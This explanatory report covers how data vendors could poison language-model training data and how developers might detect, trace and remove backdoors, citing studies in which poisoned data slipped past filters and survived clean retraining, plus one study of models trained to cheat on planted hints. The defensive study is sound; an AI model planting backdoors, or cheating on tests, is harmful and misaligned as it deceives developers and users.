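A trial period does not protect against a patient attacker, or against someone who breaks into a vendor the developer already trusts. Mercor, for example, was well established when hackers broke in. No large developer seems to have published its rules for trial periods, or a test of whether they work.

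### What automatic filters catch

Nobody can read every item, so developers would like software to find the bad ones. Several teams tested such filters in 2026, and how well they worked depended almost entirely on how obvious the poisoned items were.

Draganov and colleagues tried to detect poisoned data with an AI judge and with a filter that looks for unusual word counts. On a standard backdoor dataset, with the odd word "BadMagick" as its trigger, both caught every poisoned item. On their own data, neither caught more than 6 per cent, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Without that description, the judge flagged clean data more often than poisoned data.

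Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested an attack in which a contributor tampers with training data to steal other contributors' questions. The attacker adds examples that make the finished model more likely to repeat those questions, then collects the questions by chatting with the model. With 50 such examples among about 5,000 honest ones, the share of questions that one model repeated almost word for word rose from 2.4 to 8.8 per cent. An annotator could in principle use this method to steal data that the developer bought from somebody else.

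They tested four kinds of filter on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. The clean-data figures for their experiment are worked out from the precision they report:

| Poisoned data | Filter | Poison caught | Clean data wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | Unusual word counts | 100% | 0% |
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | AI judge | 100% | 6% |
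| Phantom Transfer | AI judge, told nothing about the attack | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Phantom Transfer | AI judge, told exactly how it works | 1.4–5.8% | – |
| Examples that make a model leak questions | Best of three anomaly detectors | 39% | About 1% |
| Examples that make a model leak questions | AI judge | 4% | About 5% |

The 39 per cent overstates how much the detector would help a developer. Furukawa and Oprea set it to flag 2 per cent of the examples because they knew that about 2 per cent were poisoned, which a developer would not know. Even with that result, about 60 poisoned examples would remain, and 50 had been enough for the attack.

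Rewriting every answer with another model worked somewhat better against Phantom Transfer than filtering did, but unevenly. It cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as a favourite from 64 to 44 per cent, and the rate at which the smaller GPT-4.1 mini mentioned Reagan from 78 to 24 per cent.

Most of the Phantom Transfer datasets were entirely poisoned, so a vendor that supplied only a small share of the training data would have a weaker effect. The attack also gave models a fondness for a person, a country or a religion, which is very different from making them write insecure code. Phantom Transfer is therefore better evidence of the limits of filters than of the danger from any particular vendor.

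Filters can also remove the wrong examples. Wu and colleagues tried to find poisoned examples by looking for those that were still hardest for a model after it had trained on them. The poisoned examples turned out to be the easiest, and on two of the three tasks almost all of them ranked as easier than the clean ones. Discarding the easiest examples would have worked much better, but it would also have removed many good, simple examples, and a developer would not know in advance whether to discard the easiest or the hardest.

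*GradSentry* (2026) describes another approach, which is to calculate how training on each example would change the model's output layer and discard examples whose changes spread across unusually many directions. Many older filters compare examples with each other, which works poorly when the poisoned group is tiny. GradSentry would have to work on data as bland as Phantom Transfer's before a developer could rely on it.

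The guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tested did little better against most of their poisoned agent data. Filters are still worth running, because they take few resources to run and force an attacker to avoid obvious triggers. It is unknown which filters the leading developers use. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies were auditing their finished models but not yet keeping tamper-proof records of the data used to train them.

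### Meta buys 49 per cent of Scale AI

If a developer can't check the work well enough, it can change who does it. Several large companies did so in 2025, though they were worried about leaks rather than tampering.

That June, Meta paid around $15 billion in cash for 49 per cent of Scale AI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The shares carried no voting rights, but Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on Meta's most ambitious AI project. He kept a seat on Scale AI's board, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta's competitors now had to consider whether the labelling instructions they gave Scale AI might help Meta guess their plans.

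Google was Scale AI's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million that year, according to Storyboard18. Within days, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave Scale and was talking to other vendors. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull back too.

OpenAI's finance chief at first said the company would keep working with Scale AI, but Fortune soon reported that OpenAI was phasing out the work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Winds Down Involvement With Scale AI* adds that Scale AI had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that the relationship had been winding down for six to 12 months. The deal therefore probably hastened OpenAI's departure more than it caused it. OpenAI could also leave more easily than Google, which had a large workload to move.

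Scale AI told Silva that it remains an independent company. Leaving Scale might not solve the problem, because at least nine other data companies have taken money from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Google's 2019 investment in Labelbox, for example, came with a board seat. A developer that leaves a vendor because of its owner should check who has invested in the next one.

### Many vendors or few?

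Spreading the work limits how much data any one vendor supplies, but gives attackers more firms to try. Suppose each vendor has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, and all of them supply equal amounts:

| Number of vendors | Chance that at least one is compromised | Share of the data from each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |

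Buying from 20 vendors is safer than buying from one if the threat is a general slant in the data, because a slant has to outweigh the honest data and one vendor's twentieth of the total probably won't. It may be less safe if the threat is a backdoor. A few hundred poisoned examples or fewer were enough to create one in several experiments, and each of the 20 vendors would supply 5,000 items of a 100,000-item order. An attacker would therefore have 20 vendors to target, and compromising any one of them might be enough.

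Using more vendors also means more checking, because the number of items a reviewer must read hardly depends on the size of the batch. To have the same 95 per cent chance of catching a problem at each vendor, a developer must read 600 items from every one, or 12,000 items for 20 vendors, even if the total amount of data stays the same.

The equal shares in the table are also unrealistic, because vendors often specialise by language or subject. The vendors may not be independent either, since they can share software, subcontractors or annotators. A sensible compromise might be to use a handful of vendors, with at least two on every important subject and no subcontractor in common. The big developers already use several vendors each, but they have not explained how they divide the work.

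### Employees

A developer can avoid vendors by having its own staff label data. Huxiu reports that nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers do some work on data, and that at some Chinese developers whole teams label data while they wait for computer time. One industry insider credited the strength of ByteDance's video models to senior people who set the labelling standards and did the work themselves. The insider said nobody wanted to lead a similar effort on ByteDance's language models because promotions went to people who published papers.

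Employees who label data are easier to identify and supervise than a subcontractor's home workers, and the data can stay in the building. But they are also insiders, with more access to the rest of the company than any outside annotator has. A company also can't easily employ specialists, such as cardiologists, tax lawyers or Swahili poets, for only two weeks each.

Hiring experts directly would not save much. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). A developer that paid the same people the same rates could save at most a third of what it pays Mercor, and that saving would have to cover finding, testing and managing them.

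A purchasing manager told Huxiu that some data work comes close to the limits of copyright and privacy law, and that vendors serve as convenient go-betweens. A developer that outsources to distance itself from such work may not want to look closely at what its vendor does.

### AI-generated feedback

The developer can also use an AI model instead of people to compare answers. This removes the annotators, their managers and the subcontractors from the process, and a model can rate a million pairs without anyone outside the company seeing them.

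Demand for people has not collapsed. Mercor reportedly earned more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some researchers expect simulated software environments to replace human feedback for some tasks, but developers also buy many of those environments from vendors, including Mercor.

A developer that uses a model as the judge has to trust whatever shaped that model. A slanted AI judge skews every rating in the same direction, while a dishonest annotator affects only a tiny share of them. The slant may also spread to models from other companies. In Phantom Transfer, answers written by Google's Gemma 3 passed a hidden preference on to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. So a developer that replaces its vendors with a model trained on those vendors' old data may keep a problem it was trying to remove.

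The developer can reduce this risk by using judges from two different model families and having its own staff rate a random sample of the same pairs. If the judges and the staff disagree mostly on one subject, the developer can investigate that subject first.

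## If a vendor proves compromised, can its contributions be found and removed?

Suppose the developer's checks found nothing and it trained its model. A vendor then reports that an intruder had been able to change data on its labelling platform, and that it doesn't know whether the intruder did. The warning may have taken several days to pass up the chain to the developer. The vendor had delivered 5,000 preference pairs a week for six weeks, and the intruder had access in weeks two, three and four. The developer mixed the vendor's 30,000 pairs with 70,000 from other vendors, and the model is now on sale.

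### Finding the items

The obvious pairs to suspect are the 15,000 that the vendor delivered during those three weeks. Some of these are probably unaltered, since an intruder would rarely change everything. Pairs delivered later could also be affected. If the intruder rewrote a sentence in the rating guidelines in week four and nobody noticed, honest annotators may have followed it until the project ended.

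To do better, the developer needs a provenance record for each pair. For this kind of investigation, it would have to contain:

- a permanent identifier, and the prompt and answers as the developer first sent them
- every individual rating, with the time and a code for the annotator, the reviewer and the firm
- every later change, with the old value, the new value and the account that made it
- the version of the guidelines that the annotator saw
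- the delivery file, and every training run that used the pair

Only the developer can fill in the training runs. It should also receive the rest as the work proceeds, because an intruder with an administrator's powers could edit a log that exists only at the vendor. How many pairs fall under suspicion depends on which of these records survive:

| What the developer can look up | Pairs under suspicion |
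|---|---|
| Every change made after review | Perhaps 400 |
| Delivery dates | 15,000 |
| The vendor's name | 30,000 |
| Nothing, because it merged the files without noting their source | 100,000 |

A hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file or a single item, can show whether somebody changed a pair. Changing one rating from +2 to −2 produces a completely different hash. The platform can calculate a hash when the annotator submits a rating and send that hash straight to the developer, who recalculates it from the delivered pair. A mismatch means that the pair changed in between. Reviewers also make legitimate corrections, and each one needs a new hash and a log entry. Hashes that the vendor calculates only at export would miss any earlier change.

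A digital signature combines the hash with a secret key, so it also shows which firm or account signed the item. An intruder who obtains the key can sign altered data, so the vendor should store the key outside the labelling platform.

Hashes and signatures don't help if the intruder logged in as an annotator and rated pairs dishonestly, because nothing changed after the ratings were made. The developer would instead need to know which account rated each pair, using annotator codes that stay the same from week to week. If the intruder used six accounts, the codes might narrow the search to 300 pairs. If the vendor stripped the codes before delivery, to protect its workers' privacy or to hide a subcontractor, all 15,000 pairs would remain suspect.

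Ordinary data processing can also destroy the records needed to trace data to a vendor. A developer that keeps only the average of several ratings can't remove a suspect annotator's rating and recalculate. Paraphrasing a prompt changes its hash, so the developer needs to record a link between the new version and the old one. A program that removes near-duplicates may keep one vendor's copy and discard the evidence that another vendor sent the same item.

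*DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind a behaviour and to refuse requests that would draw on a dataset the developer has switched off. This avoids retraining, but the developer has to set it up in advance. Switching off a vendor that supplied ordinary chat data might also make the model refuse many ordinary requests.

### Tracing what the items touched

The developer next has to list every model trained on the suspect pairs, starting with its checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training). Any checkpoint saved before training reached the first suspect batch is unaffected by this vendor's compromise.

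If the developer used the vendor's preference pairs to train a reward model, deleting the pairs changes neither the reward model nor the language model trained with its scores. To remove their influence, the developer would have to retrain the reward model without them and then repeat the reinforcement learning that relied on it.

The affected language model may also have written demonstrations for its successor, judged other models' answers, or served as the teacher for a smaller, cheaper model. None of that data carries the vendor's name, and the Phantom Transfer experiment showed that reading synthetic data is not enough to show that it is safe. The developer therefore needs to have recorded which model and version wrote or judged each item.

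OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* comes closest to a public account of such a clean-up, although the problem was accidental and no vendor was involved. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. That personality produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", and a feedback loop in training spread the usage to other modes.

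OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the personality. A developer that receives a warning should therefore check the models it is still training as well as those it has released. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, but they would have seen no sign of a backdoor.

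No developer seems to have published an account of removing deliberately tampered vendor data from a model.

### Measuring an item's influence

If the model has done something suspicious, the developer can try to work out which training items taught it to. The direct method is to remove an item, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing that 15,000 times is out of the question. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the basic formula, which in simpler notation is

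influence of item z on answer q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) lists how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would affect its error on the training item z, and g(q) does the same for the suspicious answer q. The program compares the lists by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights, g(q) is (2, −1), and we ignore H⁻¹. An item with the list (3, −2) scores 6 + 2 = 8, so it probably made the answer more likely. An item with (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 = 0 and had no effect.

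H describes how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more importance to directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains, because a small push moves the model further in those directions. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

The formula also assumes that training stopped exactly at a minimum of the error, which rarely happens with large models. Backdoors pose a further problem because the formula estimates the effect of removing one item at a time. If 250 items produce the same backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the other 249 still produce it.

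#### On preference data

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They trained only a small add-on to the model, with 42 million adjustable numbers, and compressed the list for each preference pair from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 15,000 pairs, this cuts storage from 2.4 terabytes to under 4 gigabytes.

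The researchers then flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels in one dataset to favour longer answers, and 4.17 per cent in another to favour flattering ones. Influence scores found the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or several standard outlier detectors. When the researchers applied the method to the original dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled.

The method needs a set of trusted examples of good judgement. To find the bias towards length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was also concise. A developer that didn't suspect this bias would have had no reason to assemble that set.

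#### On larger models and repeated lessons

Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In their own experiments, they tested which text a model had learned from by removing all the sentences with a certain grammatical feature, or about a certain fact, and training a second model without them. The examples rated influential were relevant on average, but many did not contain the feature or fact. Their models were small and of an old type, but the finding is still a good reason not to accuse an annotator on the basis of a high influence score.

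Training documents are even harder to trace when many of them teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion parameters invented facts and varied the number of documents that taught each one. TRAK, a popular attribution method, found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10 per cent when each had 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

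Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the way training measures error. If the model gives a word the probability p, the standard measure multiplies that word's contribution by (1 − p). A word that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it otherwise would. A model that has learned a backdoor well predicts the backdoor's output with confidence, so those words count for little. Yu and colleagues removed the (1 − p) factor and scored each document only by its most influential words, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on a backdoor from a data vendor.

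An ordinary keyword search did well throughout the tests because the invented facts contained distinctive words. A developer that already knows the trigger should search for it before calculating anything.

Finding influential items is also only useful if removing them helps. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the real effects of removing or reweighting data. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Researchers planted false facts in training data, for instance replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retrained the model. It repeated the false facts less often than when simpler methods chose the examples to remove.

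All these methods start from an output or action of the model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that needs as few as one affected example, but the three-week intruder may not have left even one.

### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

If the developer has no suspicious answer to start from, it can examine the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded several years of work on this through its TrojAI programme. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

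Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models that can be compared with clean ones, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes much more computing power but was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

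Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be so subtle. They also found that ordinary models develop similar weaknesses on their own, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, so finding such a weakness does not show that anyone tampered with the data.

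TrojAI concentrated on models whose training data the defender could not see. A developer that can search the suspect data has far fewer possible triggers to try. GPT-2, an early language model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 127 trillion three-token sequences. If the 15,000 suspect prompts contain 200 words each, they include at most 3 million three-word phrases. The developer could rule out most of these because they don't recur in the suspect data or are common elsewhere, then try the rest on the model. This would find a trigger that is a fixed phrase, but not one that is a subject or a tone of voice.

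Boisvert and colleagues tested a newer detector, Watch the Weights, on their poisoned agents. It compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags any task that activates those directions unusually strongly. It flagged every task that contained the trigger, but also 97 per cent of the harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to differences between the test tasks and the examples they used to calibrate the detector on normal behaviour. But the web agent's examples came from the same simulated websites as its tests, so choosing better ones may not be easy.

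A clean result from any of these detectors is therefore weak evidence that the intruder did nothing.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

The most reliable repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the suspect data and repeat the later training without it. The developer then has to decide how much data to leave out. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when only some of the bad data is found. They added a trigger to 500 training images, or 1 per cent of a dataset, then retrained an image classifier from scratch without the ones they treated as found. Retraining brought no improvement when less than 80 per cent of the altered images had been found, because the classifier could still learn the backdoor from the rest.

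The exact figure may not apply to language models, but the same thing could happen with preference pairs. If the intruder altered 300 of the 15,000 pairs and reviewers found 200, the other 100 would go back into training. Leaving out all 15,000 removes every altered pair but also discards 14,700 good ones. Data is expensive, but a developer about to retrain a model should probably leave them all out rather than risk having to retrain twice.

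If the developer knows what the bad data teaches but can't find all of it, it can also try to stop the model from learning that behaviour during retraining. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted an unwanted trait in post-training data and prevented the model from learning it, for example by adjusting the reward or excluding the affected words from training.

#### What it costs to start again

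Much of the research on removing data assumes that retraining is too expensive. That is often true of pretraining, but vendors' data is usually added after pretraining. Training twice on a million demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each uses 2 billion tokens, which is 0.02 per cent of a pretraining run on 10 trillion tokens.

Reinforcement learning costs far more than fine-tuning, because the model has to attempt each task many times. Suppose that pretraining costs 100 units, reinforcement learning 50, and fine-tuning and preference data less than one between them. These are invented figures, and the cost of reinforcement learning in particular varies a great deal:

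| Where the suspect data entered | Where the developer can restart | Units to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the last fifth of reinforcement learning | Just before those tasks | 10 |
| Preference pairs for the reward model | After supervised fine-tuning | About 50 |
| Demonstrations | After pretraining | About 50 |
| Pretraining, through text that an affected model wrote | From the beginning | About 150 |

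In this example, a developer that kept its checkpoints could replace the vendor's preference pairs for a third of the cost of a new model. It would also have to buy new pairs, repeat its safety tests and wait several weeks. The cost could triple if the developer had deleted its checkpoints or used an affected model to generate pretraining text for the next one.

#### Training in separable shards

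A developer can reduce the retraining needed to remove data by dividing its training set into shards in advance. In a method called SISA, it trains a separate model on each shard and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. To remove an item, it retrains only the model whose shard contained it, which is a twentieth of the work if there are 20 equal shards.

Sharding saves almost no retraining if the bad items are scattered. If 100 of them fall at random into 20 shards, the developer can expect to retrain 99.4 per cent of the shards. Goel and colleagues say this kind of method also fails when some bad items remain undiscovered, since the retrained model learns from them again.

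Giving each vendor its own shard would solve both problems, because the developer could discard a compromised vendor's shard without knowing which items were bad. But 20 language models, each trained on a twentieth of the data, would probably perform worse than one trained on all of it, and would cost more to run. The idea might suit reward models better. A developer could train one per vendor, average their scores, and drop the model of any vendor that proved compromised. The developer would still have to repeat any reinforcement learning that had used the average.

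### Repairing the model without starting again

The repair that takes the least computing is to continue training on clean data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that this works quite well against sabotage meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. When they poisoned 1,250 training images, an image classifier's accuracy fell to 69.6 per cent. Further training on clean images, with a tenth of the original computing, raised it to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent of a model retrained from scratch.

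Training on clean data usually failed to remove attacks on particular inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned data shifts a model's weights in a direction at right angles to the changes clean data produces, so clean training doesn't reverse the shift. This would help explain why the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' agents survived training on thousands of clean examples. Sanderson and colleagues argue that even when clean preference training appears to remove a backdoor, it may only have hidden it.

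Machine unlearning goes further and uses the bad items to remove what the model learned from them. One simple version trains the model in reverse on those items to increase its error on them. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods on image classifiers and on GPT-2, giving each method every poisoned item and again allowing a tenth of the original computing effort. No method removed every kind of poison or consistently matched retraining from scratch. In the sabotage test, training in reverse reduced the classifier to random guessing. Many of the methods had passed the usual test of unlearning, which checks whether an outsider can tell that an item was in the training data. A developer relying on that test could wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

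Those methods were given every bad item, but a developer will rarely have them all. When Goel and colleagues supplied only 10 per cent of the poisoned images, one method still removed the backdoor by weakening the weights that matter most to the known bad items. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points on one dataset and three on another. It failed completely when the attacker had swapped the labels of two classes, such as cats and dogs, probably because no small group of weights was responsible. A dishonest annotator's labels could resemble swapped labels more than a backdoor.

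#### Replies from 2024 to 2026

*Potion* (2024) improved on these results, cutting the average accuracy lost in removing a backdoor from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, found that Potion works well when the bad items share a pattern, such as a trigger, but not when somebody has mislabelled items at random. Their method adds new neurons to the model, steers the corrupted data towards them and then switches them off. It performed well on both kinds of corruption when between 10 and 100 per cent of the bad items had been identified. But they tested it only on classifiers that sort images into ten categories, and a language model has many more abilities that removal could damage.

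In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied how to remove backdoors from language models when the trigger is unknown. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each containing several backdoors. For example, one trigger made a model switch to French, and another made it write in capitals. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on texts in which the trigger appeared and nothing unusual followed.

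Removing one backdoor often suppressed other, untargeted ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that controlled capital letters also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect. A developer could therefore plant a harmless backdoor of its own and remove it, hoping to suppress the intruder's too. The removal took only 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens, so trying this would take very little compute.

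It would not be safe to rely on this kind of removal. Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived almost every attempt to remove another type of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues also planted only triggers that were sequences of three unusual words, while an intruder might use a subject or a tone as the trigger. The developer would have no way to tell whether an unknown backdoor was gone.

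A developer has a better chance if it has already seen the bad behaviour. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models with 4 and 20 billion parameters to misbehave, in one case by cheating on multiple-choice questions that contained a planted hint. Their method, PEARL, suppressed the misbehaviour without making the models less accurate, and the effect lasted through further training. PEARL's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was greatest when the misbehaviour was broad. The tools in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) instead trace accidental bad behaviours to the training data behind them. One model had learned to reject true statements. Removing examples that rejected false statements reduced this, as did adding examples that accepted true ones.

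These replies make unlearning more useful as a stopgap. Reese and colleagues still describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem, because a defender can reduce the threat but can never be certain that the model is clean.

### When to withdraw the model

Retraining takes weeks, and meanwhile the developer has to decide what its customers should use. If the developer knows the trigger, it can block inputs that contain the trigger. It can also disable an agent's most dangerous abilities, such as sending data to unfamiliar addresses. If the suspect data could only have made answers slightly too long, leaving the model in use is reasonable.

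Withdrawing the model is the only sure remedy when the tampering could cause serious harm, the developer doesn't know the trigger, and nothing outside the model would stop the harmful action. The developer can offer an earlier model in its place if that model was never trained on the suspect data or on an affected model's output. The withdrawal can end once the developer has retrained from a clean checkpoint. If the developer has no clean checkpoint, or can't identify one from its records, it has to train a new model from scratch.

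In the three-week case, the developer doesn't know whether anyone changed a label. It would have to weigh the sales it would certainly lose by withdrawing the model against the risk of a backdoor that may not exist, and many companies would keep selling the model.

Withdrawal also works only while the developer controls the model. A developer that has published the weights can warn people and release a replacement, but it can't recall downloaded copies or the models built from them.
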